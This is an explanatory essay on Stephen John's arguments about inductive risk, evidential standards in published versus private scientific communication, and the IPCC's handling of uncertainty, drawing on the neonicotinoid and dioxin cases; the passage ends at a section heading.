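# Stephen John on inductive risk and the value-free ideal, and what follows for claims about AI

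## What is inductive risk, and why is it thought to bring values into science?

Inductive risk is the risk of error in asserting or accepting a claim that the evidence supports but does not prove. Nearly all scientific claims carry this risk, since scientists reason from their samples and experiments to cases they have not examined. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers have argued that a scientist who takes this risk has to judge how bad an error would be, and that this is a moral judgment. Others have argued that scientists can leave that judgment to whoever uses their results.

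Stephen John is Hatton Professor in the Philosophy of Public Health at the University of Cambridge, whose page *Professor Stephen John* lists two of his papers on this debate, both from 2015. He asks when the evidence is strong enough for a scientist to say something, and to whom.

In an everyday example, a guest asks a cook whether a cake contains nuts. The cook has read most of the labels and is fairly sure that it doesn't. If she says "this cake has no nuts in it" and is wrong, she has asserted a false claim, which is a false positive. If she declines to say so and the cake has no nuts, she has failed to assert a true claim, which is a false negative. "Positive" here refers to the assertion, not to the presence of nuts. Without further evidence, she can lower her chance of one error only by raising her chance of the other.

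Most people would say that a cook needs to be surer that a cake contains no walnuts if her guest is allergic to them than if the guest merely dislikes them. The value-free ideal conflicts with this judgment, at least for science. It holds that non-epistemic values (moral, political or economic ones) should play no part in justifying scientific findings, and that only values that bear on truth, such as accuracy, may do so. A cook who followed the ideal would judge the cake by the labels and the recipe alone, and the allergy would matter only when the guest decided whether to eat it.

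Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values guide the choice of research topics and rule out cruel experiments, but they want to keep values out of the step from evidence to conclusion. Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), reconstructs two reasons for this. Scientists who let their own values into their findings may make other people's decisions for them, and may fall into wishful thinking.

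### How sure is sure enough?

For actions, decision theory has a standard answer. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here the loss from acting on the claim when it is false, compared with holding back. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, the loss from holding back when the claim is true, compared with acting. Acting goes wrong only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, and a line of algebra turns this into a threshold:

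p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose an allergic reaction would be 99 times as bad as going without cake. The threshold is then 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99. For the guest who merely dislikes walnuts, an unpleasant mouthful and a missed dessert might be equally bad, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the cook is 90% sure, the guest who dislikes walnuts should eat the cake and the allergic guest should not, though the evidence is the same for both. The threshold depends only on how bad one outcome is relative to the other, so the cook doesn't need a unit for measuring badness.

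This reasoning predates John. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrated it with the example of a skater who wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold. Dressel gives a more general version with two quantities, C_FP for false positives and C_FN for false negatives. C_FP is the value of an averted error minus the value of an error, and C_FN is the value of a truth acted on minus the value of a truth missed.

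The formula governs action. The debate that John inherited is about whether anything like it also governs what scientists accept and assert.

### Rudner's argument and two ways out

Richard Rudner thought that inductive risk brings values into science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their role as scientists, which is why the title includes "qua", meaning "in the role of". He accepted that science exists only because people value it, that values influence which problems scientists choose, and that scientists have feelings like everyone else. He thought these points were too weak, because an opponent could accept them all and reply that none concerns the scientific method itself.

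Rudner argued that the scientific method itself requires value judgments. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

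Statistical tests make this decision easy to see. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, gives the example of a researcher who compares cancer rates in people exposed to a chemical with rates in a control group. The exposed group has more cancer, but chance might explain the difference, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off for treating the result as evidence of a link. A looser cut-off raises the risk of accepting a false link, while a stricter one raises the risk of missing a real one. Researchers usually use a conventional cut-off, such as 5% or 1%, but doing so still strikes a balance between the two errors, whether or not they have thought about it.

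Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose that tests on a sample give some probability to the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on what the vaccine is for, which the hypothesis does not specify. A physician may want to inoculate children with it and a veterinarian may want to inoculate pet monkeys, and a probability that is high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of these users badly. Jeffrey noted that adopting the most demanding user's threshold does not help, because that threshold is wrong for everyone else. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which bear on many different choices where the consequences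 of error vary widely.

Jeffrey's remedy was to have the scientist report the probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each weigh how bad a mistake would be in their own case. Gregor Betz has since defended the value-free ideal in a similar way, by appealing to carefully hedged claims. Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that it looks little like science as we know it. Textbooks of electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

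Isaac Levi gave a different response in 1960. As Franco (2024) explains in *A Historical Perspective on Value Judgments, Value-Neutrality, and Values in Science*, Levi thought that Jeffrey had conflated accepting a hypothesis as true with acting on it. A person can accept that something is true without having a practical aim. Acceptance still requires a minimum probability, but Levi held that the "canons of inference", standards that all scientists share, set this minimum, not the wishes of the investigator or of the people the investigator serves. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, lists simplicity, scope and explanatory power among these canons, and credits this line of argument with helping to give the value-free ideal its modern form.

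The argument is weakest in moving from shared standards to a definite threshold. Simplicity and scope may help a scientist rank two theories, but it is hard to see how they could show that 0.95 is enough and 0.9 is not. Magnus makes the related point that wanting to believe truths and wanting to avoid falsehoods are both respectable scientific motives, and nothing in the theory of knowledge determines how much of one to give up for the other.

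Levi still has supporters. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen cites the discovery of the Higgs boson as a case where physicists used pragmatic considerations but not value judgments to decide what to believe. Douglas sees value judgments in particle physics too. She argues that physicists there can demand very strong evidence because withholding acceptance harms hardly anyone, while a premature announcement brings embarrassment and wasted effort. Both readings fit the physicists' behaviour, so fields where a mistake can injure people are a better test.

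### Douglas on responsibility for error

Heather Douglas took up the argument in a 2000 paper and then in the book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Where Rudner had analysed what accepting a hypothesis involves, Douglas starts from ordinary morality. Everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent, and so to think about the harm that their mistakes could foreseeably do. Scientists have this duty in their work too. People believe scientists, and are mostly right to, so a scientist's mistaken statement has foreseeable effects on what others do. Weighing those effects takes moral values as well as scientific ones.

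In *For Values in Science*, Brown points out that the argument from inductive risk applies only where somebody could foresee that an error would have consequences outside science. He thinks the argument is sound in those cases, and he reports a near consensus against the value-free ideal among philosophers who specialise in the subject.

Douglas's best-known case concerns dioxin, an industrial contaminant. Researchers dosed rats with it for two years, killed them and examined slides of their livers for signs of cancer. Toxicologists disagreed about some of the slides, and Douglas discusses three separate evaluations made over twelve years. Repeating the study with better methods would have cost millions of dollars, so somebody had to decide how to classify the doubtful slides. Calling every borderline slide malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous and invites stricter regulation than the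 facts may warrant, while calling them all harmless invites regulation that is too weak. The case extends Rudner's argument because the pathologist faces the risk of error while still describing the data, before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Douglas holds that values may help to settle how much evidence is enough for a conclusion, which she calls an indirect role, but may not serve as a reason for the conclusion, which she calls a direct role. A pathologist may ask for more evidence before calling a slide harmless, because people could die if he is wrong. He may not call it harmless because he hopes that dioxin is safe. Magnus adds that the two roles involve different values. The indirect role concerns how bad it would be to believe a claim if it turned out to be false, and the direct role concerns how bad it would be for the claim to be true. Douglas thinks that a scientist's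 response to new evidence helps to tell the roles apart. Someone whose values play only the indirect role should shift position as the uncertainty shrinks. Someone who never does either has extreme views about one kind of error or is using values in place of evidence, and Douglas thinks that either is a good reason not to rely on that person.

### Does reporting a probability avoid the problem?

If Jeffrey is right, much of this is irrelevant, since scientists could report their probabilities and leave others to weigh the possible errors. Rudner anticipated this proposal. He argued that to state that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 is to accept another hypothesis about that probability, which could also be wrong and lead to harm. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. They should only assign probabilities. Henschen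 agrees with Jeffrey on this point, and argues that assigning a probability without accepting a further claim about it is unlikely to start an endless regress.

This seems defensible as an account of a scientist's own thinking, since a person can be 90% confident of rain without holding any view about her own confidence. It is less convincing for a published report, because a probability stated there is an assertion that readers will act on and that may be badly wrong.

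The dioxin slides support the stronger of the two replies to Jeffrey, because it does not depend on whether assigning a probability counts as accepting anything. Any probability that dioxin causes cancer in rats depends on how the pathologists read the borderline slides, so the figure the regulator receives already reflects how they handled the risk of error. Henschen suggests calculating the result twice, once with every borderline slide counted as malignant and once with every one counted as harmless, and using the two answers as bounds. That would help with the slides, but Brown, drawing on earlier work, argues that a typical study involves too many such choices, interacting in too complicated a way, for scientists to leave them all to the user.

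Dressel has recently defended the value-free ideal in Jeffrey's Bayesian style, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. He imagines a perfect scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. This scientist still needs a threshold for making uncertain choices, such as whether to use a particular model. Dressel assigns a weight, T, to the scientific gains and losses from a choice, and the remaining weight, 1 − T, to its effects on the rest of the world. The scientist is free to set T at 1, in which case the threshold depends only on matters such as whether the model would open up new research or lead other scientists into error. A perfect scientist can therefore face inductive risk without having to consult moral values, so Rudner's "must" is too strong.

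One can object that ignoring the rest of the world is itself a moral choice. Dressel grants that it may be, but thinks the point is trivial because it amounts to saying that value-free science is permissible, which anyone who follows the ideal already believes. However, he defends the ideal only partly, since he also concludes that in some cases the perfect scientist should set T below 1 and take the outside consequences into account. This leaves Douglas's argument largely intact, because it was always about what scientists ought to do.

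If scientists sometimes ought to weigh the consequences of error, they must decide whose losses to consider. Rudner's examples came from factory quality control, where everyone knows what the product is for. In Jeffrey's example, a physician and a veterinarian want different things from the same batch of vaccine. Jeffrey mentioned that, instead of reporting probabilities, the scientist could decide separately for each of them whether the hypothesis was acceptable. Someone who advises a known client can do that. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appeal to the difference between private and public decisions. Unlike a cook who can ask her guest about allergies, a scientist writing a journal article cannot ask future readers what they stand to lose. John builds on this contrast,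 which he describes as one between private and public communication. It raises the question of whether the amount of evidence a scientist needs before speaking depends on who is listening.

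## Why does John want published science to keep one high standard of evidence?

In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), John argues that a scientist who advises a known client should adjust her standard of evidence to what that client stands to lose, but a scientist who publishes for anyone to read should keep to one high standard. His main example is research on pesticides and bees.

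### From accepting to asserting

John thinks Rudner's argument about which hypotheses scientists accept works better as a claim about what scientists owe to the people they speak to. The harm that worried Douglas comes when people believe a biologist who tells them a pesticide is harmless to bees and act on what she said, not when she privately reaches that conclusion. This version of the argument also weakens Levi's reply to Rudner, because even if a person can accept a claim as true without any practical aim, she still has to decide how sure to be before she tells a farmer that a spray is safe.

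John calls the resulting duty the floating standards obligation. A speaker's standard for asserting a claim should match the standard her audience should use for accepting it. The cook follows it when she checks every label for the allergic guest but not for the one who merely dislikes walnuts. Because her standard depends on the one the audience *should* use, she may not be reckless just because a guest is reckless about his own allergy.

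The duty John describes is narrower than Douglas's, which covers all the foreseeable harm a mistake could do. John counts only the harm that results from the intended audience deferring to the speaker. If a toxicologist tells a water company that a chemical is safe, how sure she should be depends partly on how ill the company's customers could become if she is wrong, but not on what an eavesdropper might do with her words.

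Brown traces this restriction to the intuition that scientists are not responsible for how bad actors interpret their work. He rejects that intuition, because speakers can often foresee what bad actors will do and may be responsible for it. However, much of the harm that bad actors do does not depend on error. A mob that would attack a factory on hearing that its chemical causes cancer would do so whether or not the claim was true, so more evidence would not protect the factory. Brown's objection is stronger where the harm depends on the claim being false, as when campaigners seize on a mistaken report that a vaccine is dangerous.

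### Why publication is different

The floating standards obligation suits what John calls private communication, where speakers know in advance who their audience is. Scientists who advise a government department are communicating privately in this sense, even though both sides are public bodies. A journal article is public communication because its authors cannot identify their audience in advance.

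John argues that the obligation cannot apply to scientists writing journal articles, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought" implies "can"). Scientists cannot know what all their readers stand to lose. Even if they did, one published statement could not suit everyone, just as no single verdict on Jeffrey's vaccine suited both the physician and the veterinarian.

Brown replies that authors can foresee some readers' reactions even when they cannot list the readers. He reports that John anticipates this objection and answers that the consequences of publishing are hard to balance and the harms of error are hard to trace. Brown thinks this is true only in some cases. He seems right that the impossibility argument does not settle the matter. Authors cannot match every reader's standard, but they could still guess who their main readers will be and pick a compromise. John therefore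 needs a positive reason for a fixed standard, and a further reason for a high one.

John draws on the philosopher of science Torsten Wilholt to support a fixed standard. In *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), Wilholt points out that researchers who choose a method trade off how reliable its positive results are, how reliable its negative results are, and how often it gives a definite result at all. If every laboratory chose its own balance, anyone building on a result would first have to find out how much risk that laboratory had taken. A shared convention makes this unnecessary, much as a rule about which side of the road to drive on means drivers don't have to negotiate with each other.

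John wants the shared standard to be high so that nearly every reader can rely on what scientists assert, including readers for whom a false positive would be very harmful. Coordination alone wouldn't require this, since scientists could also coordinate on a low standard. In *From Social Values to P‐Values*, John (2016) argues that a person's political commitments can give her a good reason not to defer to experts. Someone who thinks needless regulation is a serious harm, for example, may want more proof than the experts required. But John argues that she has no such reason to reject the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because its standards are so high.

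### Three readers of one article

Suppose scientists are considering whether to publish the claim that a certain pesticide harms bees. A beekeeper will read the article to decide whether to move her hives. Leaving them beside a harmful crop would be nine times as bad as moving them for nothing, so by the threshold formula she should move them if the probability of harm is above 0.10. A farmer is deciding whether to switch to a more expensive product. For him, switching needlessly would be four times as bad as failing to switch when he should, so his threshold is 0.80. The manufacturer is deciding whether to scrap its only factory, and its threshold is 0.99. The journal publishes claims only when their probability is at least 0.95.

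| Reader | Threshold | Evidence gives 0.97: the scientists assert the claim | Evidence gives 0.60: the scientists assert nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper | 0.10 | Can rely on the claim | Should move her hives, but has no claim to rely on |
| Farmer | 0.80 | Can rely on the claim | Is right not to switch |
| Manufacturer | 0.99 | Needs more evidence | Is right not to scrap the factory |

The fixed standard works well at 0.97. The beekeeper and the farmer can act on the claim without studying the data. The manufacturer cannot, but if it knows the journal's standard is 0.95, it knows it needs to commission more research.

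At a probability of 0.60, the high standard is convenient for everyone else but harms the beekeeper, because the scientists have told her nothing. If a needless move is a loss of 1 and damaged hives are a loss of 9, moving has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and staying has an expected loss of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so she should clearly move.

Lowering the journal's standard to 0.10 would help the beekeeper but mislead the farmer. If he believed the published claim and switched, his expected loss would be 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, compared with 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, if he hadn't. The manufacturer would lose far more. A high standard leaves some readers without help, but lowering it would give others bad advice they couldn't easily detect. John's argument is strongest here, provided that the beekeeper can get help elsewhere. She could ask one of the scientists directly, and the floating standards obligation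 would then require the scientist to give an answer suited to her needs.

She also has to understand that if the journal doesn't report a claim, its probability could be 0.60 or 0.05, or nobody may have studied it.

### The neonicotinoid dispute

Farmers often treat seeds with neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the growing plant into its pollen and nectar. In 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies of their effects on bees. A French team led by Mickaël Henry fitted honeybees with radio tags, fed some a non-lethal dose of one neonicotinoid, and found that fewer of the dosed bees returned to the hive. A British team led by Penelope Whitehorn exposed bumblebee colonies to another neonicotinoid, at levels meant to match those in fields. The exposed colonies grew more slowly and produced 85% fewer new queens.

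The British Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (DEFRA) held that the studies did not justify new restrictions on neonicotinoids, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that the pesticides posed a risk to bees. John thinks both bodies used high standards of evidence and disagreed about whether the data met them. They disputed, for example, whether the experimental doses were realistic. He rejects an explanation based on inductive risk, in which DEFRA might have demanded more proof because it worried more about farmers' losses and EFSA worried more about bees. The European Union restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018. In January 2025 the British government refused an emergency request to use one of them on sugar beet.

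The dispute also shows how people misread scientists' silence about a claim. Lord de Mauley, then a DEFRA minister, reasoned that because harm to bees was unproven, the evidence did not support it. That does not follow. In the invented example, a probability of 0.60 is well below the journal's standard, but the evidence still favours the claim and gives the beekeeper ample reason to act.

John concedes that a high public standard makes this mistake more likely, and he concedes two further problems. First, scientists who have worrying but inconclusive evidence of a serious danger may have a duty to speak out, which conflicts with a rule of silence. Second, ministers listen to scientific advisers partly because published science has earned a reputation for being right by keeping to high standards. If an adviser properly lowers her standard in private to suit a minister's decision, the minister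 may therefore trust her claim more than the evidence warrants. She can avoid this by telling the minister how strong the evidence is, though this works only if the minister remembers that her claim met a lower standard.

DEFRA's own advisers were communicating privately, so on John's premises they should have adjusted their claims to the decision ministers faced. If a temporary restriction would have been a minor loss compared with a collapse in bee numbers, they should have been willing to warn of harm on evidence too weak for a journal like *Science*.

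### Moral reasons for keeping morality out

John wants published science to keep a single high standard of evidence so that people with different needs and politics can use the same body of science. This reason is non-epistemic, but it leads him to a position close to the value-free ideal. When scientists decide whether to publish a claim, he thinks they should consider only whether the evidence meets the standard, and ignore what would happen to farmers or bees if they were wrong. Similarly, a football referee applies the offside rule without asking which team deserves to win, even though the people who wrote the rule were trying to make a good game.

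A familiar objection to two-level defences like this one is that if a rule exists to do good, it is hard to see why anyone should follow it when breaking it would do more good. Brown presses this objection by arguing that false negatives matter as much as false positives. The reasons for a high standard can therefore be outweighed in particular cases, he argues, and scientists have to use value judgments to identify those cases. John can reply that the rule is useful only while readers trust authors not to make private exceptions. But this reply justifies only a strong presumption in favour of the rule, because preventing a grave enough danger would be worth some loss of trust. John seems to accept this when he concedes that scientists sometimes have a duty to speak out.

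Brown also doubts that one standard suits every case. In the example, raising the standard from 0.95 to 0.99 would let the manufacturer rely on anything the journal published. It would also stop the scientists from publishing a claim supported at 0.97, which was enough for the beekeeper and the farmer. Choosing between these standards means deciding whose losses matter more. John can accept this, because his theory allows values to influence the choice of standard. But the theory then provides little basis for defending any particular figure.

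In *Science, truth and dictatorship* (2019), John later gave his own account of the proper role of non-epistemic values in justification. Brown takes that paper to show that John now rejects the value-free ideal.

### Whom does a high standard favour?

A pesticide manufacturer loses money when scientists raise a false alarm, while beekeepers lose hives when scientists miss a real danger. A standard that makes false alarms rare and missed dangers common seems to favor the manufacturer.

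John's standard requires strong evidence before scientists assert either that a pesticide is harmful or that it is safe. When the evidence is poor, they should assert neither, and the law then determines who benefits. Silence favours the company if it may sell a pesticide until someone proves harm, but keeps the product off the market if the company must first prove safety. The bias comes from combining a high scientific standard with a law that allows sales until harm is proven, and legislators can change that law without asking scientists to lower their standards. In practice, though, ministers do read silence as safety, as Lord de Mauley did, so the objection still has some force wherever a product is already on sale.

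A more damaging objection concerns choices that scientists make long before they decide whether to publish. In *Science*'s two bee studies, the researchers had to choose a dose, the length of exposure, and what to count as harm. A laboratory that tests low doses for a week and counts only dead bees will probably find less harm than one that tests higher doses for a season and counts new queens, even if both apply the same standard of 0.95. Brown calls the general problem "values in, values out", because a neutral final step will not remove values that have already shaped the evidence. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016), in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, argue that both sides of the inductive risk debate concede too much by assuming that values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is.

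This makes John's reading of the neonicotinoid dispute less certain. DEFRA and EFSA may have agreed on how much proof to require and disagreed about the data, but a disagreement about whether a dose is realistic can depend on which mistake each side thinks would be worse. John's later paper *Epistemic risk paternalism* (2019) describes the wider problem that scientists may use values their audiences do not share to settle risky choices at many points in their reasoning.

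John's earlier argument could be extended to require that a published claim hold up under every reasonable choice of dose, duration and measure. Readers with different values could then rely on it. But fewer claims would pass, so scientists would be silent more often, and someone would still have to decide which choices were reasonable.

### Does openness help people trust the right claims?

A high standard is useful to the public only if people believe that scientists keep to it. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John says that non-experts implicitly rely on two premises when they learn from science. The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for scientists asserting a claim is that it meets scientific standards. The epistemological premise is that people should accept claims that meet those standards.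 John argues that climate sceptics usually accept the epistemological premise but doubt that climate science is working as it should.

John concludes that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. The case against an obligation to be sincere is the easiest to accept. A spokesperson who privately doubts her institution's consensus can still properly announce it, because listeners need to know what meets the standard, not what she believes.

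It is harder to argue that scientists can give up honesty. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor 2023) discusses John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because the villagers would not come for one. His false claim leads them to the true belief that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading, and suggests that overly precise claims about the climate might work the same way. He does want scientists to avoid the vice of "wishful speaking", which means asserting poorly established claims to promote non-epistemic ends. Figdor replies that well-leading is just as disrespectful, since it too treats people's beliefs as things to manipulate.

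Well-leading also fits badly with John's own case for high standards. If scientists assert more than their evidence supports whenever they think it will help their listeners, then the sociological premise is false, and people no longer have a good reason to defer to them.

His argument about transparency does not have this problem. Many people have an idealised picture of science in which researchers are never stubborn or partisan. Some stubbornness is useful, because a new theory may need committed supporters before there is enough evidence for it. People who hold the idealised picture may wrongly conclude that science has gone bad when they see ordinary science up close. In 2009, private emails between climate scientists became public. One scientist mentioned using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline", and in another email he said that he would help to keep two papers out of an IPCC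 report. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, agrees that the emails revealed nothing like fraud and that most of the controversy came from misreading them. *Lying increases trust in science* similarly argues that openness about bad news lowers trust because the public idealises science, and recommends correcting that picture through education.

Moore's reply to John is the most convincing, because it starts from the same case. John imagines members of the public judging scientists directly, but they usually rely on what Moore calls trust proxies, such as elected representatives, journalists and campaign groups, who have the time to learn what good practice looks like. The emails led to eight investigations, including one by a House of Commons committee whose members were not climate scientists but could study the matter far more closely than most voters.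 Moore argues that distrust can lead to scrutiny, and that scrutiny can give people better grounds for trust. Scrutiny can also improve the research. AIDS activists who challenged the design of clinical trials accepted medical science and wanted it done better.

John may still be right that releasing raw emails to everyone does harm in the short run. But well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker, and it fails if they find out about it. Someone who already doubts the sociological premise needs a way to check it, directly or through a proxy, and scientists can't provide that by keeping their work private.

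## Can careful statements of uncertainty keep values out of scientific advice?

Scientists whose evidence falls short of a high standard can still assert something weaker, such as "this pesticide probably harms bees" or "this pesticide harmed bees at the doses we tested". In 2013 Gregor Betz argued that scientists who hedge their claims carefully enough can advise governments without making moral or political judgments. He pointed to the IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, as a model. John replied in 2015 that the IPCC's example does not vindicate the value-free ideal.

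### Betz's case for hedging

Betz's motive is democratic. He thinks that democratically legitimate institutions should set a society's goals, and that a few experts would take over some of that power if they built their own values into their findings. He has a similar worry about the private choices people make by relying on scientific findings.

Betz separates two conclusions that critics draw from inductive risk. Rudner concluded that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Betz doubts this, because a scientist who faces an arbitrary choice could roll a die, and it is unclear what moral view that would commit her to. He finds Douglas's conclusion stronger, that scientists ought to weigh the consequences of error. John accepts this part of Betz's analysis. But Betz rejects an assumption behind both conclusions, that scientists must accept or reject "plain" hypotheses such as "dioxin causes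 cancer".

Scientists have many alternatives to asserting a plain hypothesis. They can report a range instead of a single figure, or repeat an analysis with several models and several levels of statistical significance. They can call an outcome possible, plausible or unlikely, or state a doubtful assumption and say what follows from it. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities, but on Betz's view they can hedge even when they know too little to assign probabilities. They can even admit that they have no idea what a policy would do.

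Betz claims that scientists can always weaken a finding until it is beyond reasonable doubt. His benchmark is facts that people act on without a second thought, such as that coal burns and that plutonium is toxic. These could in principle be false, but no decision-maker needs to worry about that. Douglas, like Rudner, had objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be mistaken. Betz answers that her argument works only if every hedged claim carries a substantial risk of error, and some, such as "We have not been able to rule this out", plainly don't.

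In the invented pesticide case, the probability of harm was 0.60, but the journal reported nothing, so the beekeeper had no information to act on. If the scientists had published that figure, she would have known to move her hives, and the farmer and the manufacturer would have known to change nothing.

Now suppose that the figure depends on whether the experimental doses were realistic. If they were, the probability of harm is 0.60, and if they weren't, it is 0.05. A report that gives only the range from 0.05 to 0.60 still helps the farmer and the manufacturer, whose thresholds are higher than anything in it. It doesn't settle the matter for the beekeeper, because her threshold of 0.10 lies inside the range. She would do better with a conditional report that gives both figures and the assumption behind each. If she thinks the doses were realistic with probability q, her overall probability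 of harm is

0.60q + 0.05(1 − q)

This is above 0.10 whenever q is above 1/11, so she should move her hives unless she is at least 91% sure that the doses were unrealistic. The conditional report keeps the scientists' values out of her decision, but it requires a beekeeper to judge whether the doses were realistic, which is a question of toxicology.

### How the IPCC reports uncertainty

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probabilities.

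| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors can also rate their confidence in a finding on a five-point scale from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree.

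Betz drew mainly on the IPCC's rules for choosing what kind of statement to make. Its 2010 guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. Where scientists barely understand a process, they should say so and give no figures. As their knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then probabilities, and finally a full probability distribution. Betz doesn't claim that IPCC authors always follow this guidance. His argument requires only that scientists can fit the form of a claim to what they know.

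Choosing the right form still takes judgment. For the IPCC's 2013 report, authors projected future warming with a set of climate models and took the range that held the middle 90% of the results. They called this range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for uncertainties that the models did not capture. That was sensible, but they could not work out from the models' output how large the allowance should be. Authors who worried more about sounding vague, or more about sounding overconfident, might have chosen another term.

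### John's reply

In *The Example of the IPCC Does Not Vindicate the Value-Free Ideal* (2015), John first argues that the IPCC does not avoid the need to "translate" claims. If its reports spelled out every uncertainty, they would be so complicated that policy makers would need interpreters. An interpreter who turned forty pages of conditional findings into "plan for a metre of sea-level rise" would take on the risk of error that the scientists had avoided.

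John next argues, by analogy with the law, that Betz misjudges the force of the critique. Jurors may convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, yet they return the plain verdict "guilty", without adding "assuming that the witness has good eyesight". If only hedged claims could be beyond reasonable doubt, no juror could reasonably convict. Plain claims can therefore meet the standard too, and the difficulty is to say how much doubt is reasonable. In a criminal court, the answer surely has something to do with how bad it is to imprison an innocent person. In *Embracing Conflict*, Bobadilla makes the same objection to Betz directly, arguing that calling a level of doubt reasonable is already a value judgment. Bobadilla adds that Betz's benchmark favours tradition over change, because it consists of whatever people are already used to relying on.

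Betz has a partial answer to this. Any threshold reflects a value judgment, but people of every political persuasion treat "coal burns" as settled, so a threshold at that level doesn't favour one group's values over another's. Betz is therefore closer to John than the title of John's reply suggests. Both want scientists to tell the public only what people with very different interests can accept, but they disagree about how far hedging can help scientists do this.

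John then considers a refined version of Betz's argument and finds that inductive risk still applies to the IPCC's work. A hedged finding is a claim about what a body of evidence supports, and someone has to decide which evidence to include. The IPCC makes little use of "grey literature", such as charity reports that no journal has reviewed. A stricter rule can leave out real dangers, but a looser one would let in more mistakes. In 2007, for example, the IPCC relied on an environmental group's report and wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued.

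The West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea levels by at least three metres if it collapsed, is a case of the latter kind. John's account draws on *The Rapid Disintegration of Consensus* (2012), by Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer. In 2001 the IPCC projected a total rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100, and reported wide agreement that the ice sheet was very unlikely to add much to sea levels this century. The following year an ice shelf elsewhere in Antarctica broke up and the glaciers behind it sped up, which existing models could not reproduce. The IPCC's scientists could not agree on what to expect, so they left rapid changes in ice flow out of the 2007 report's main projection, which was 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The top of the range was lower than in 2001, although many scientists had become more worried about the ice. Elabbar, in *Varying evidential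 standards as a matter of justice*, cites the omission as an example of the IPCC's strict standards, since the tentative findings about the ice lacked the required "pedigree". In 2021 the IPCC reported that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100.

Betz could reply that the 2007 projection was well hedged. The IPCC stated what the range left out and added that larger values were possible. But a coastal engineer who finds "0.59 metres" in a table may take it for the worst case. A logically weak claim can still lead its audience to believe more than the evidence supports, a point Elabbar credits to John among others. The IPCC had to decide how prominently to warn readers about the ice left out of the range, and it is hard to see how it could have decided well without considering the people who live on low coasts.

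John ends with a different defence of the IPCC. Its standards are so high that a country that exports oil and an island that may flood can both rely on its claims. He returned to this defence in his later paper on the IPCC. The defence fits the value-free ideal but does not clearly vindicate it, because the reasons for having such high standards are partly moral. John tentatively suggests that courts work similarly. A jury may be concerned only with whether it knows that the defendant is guilty, but the reasons for wanting juries to care about knowledge are moral. He also imagines someone who wants to banish moral values from science because science without them produces useful technology. He thinks it would be strange to say that this person denies the value-free ideal.

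Elabbar accepts much of this case for a fixed high standard but argues that it can be unjust where research is unevenly spread. The argument relies on what Wilholt calls an assessment's "power", meaning how often it gives a definite result. In one review of heatwave research, 584 of the 854 study sites were in North America, one was in South America and none were in Africa. If the IPCC demands long series of peer-reviewed observations everywhere, it will report many findings about rich regions and few about poorer regions, which are often more vulnerable. According to one analysis, its 2014 report on climate impacts mentioned Germany in connection with loss and damage almost twice as often as Bangladesh. Elabbar concludes that the IPCC should vary its standards where doing so would protect people's fundamental interests, such as basic human rights.

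This is a serious problem for John, because the people who lose most from the IPCC's silence often have the most at stake. Lower standards also put them at a disadvantage, since other governments could dismiss findings about Bangladesh as weaker than findings about Germany. The IPCC could limit that disadvantage by clearly marking which findings rest on thinner evidence. Hedging would then be useful, even though it would not make the IPCC value-free.

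### A more modest case for hedging

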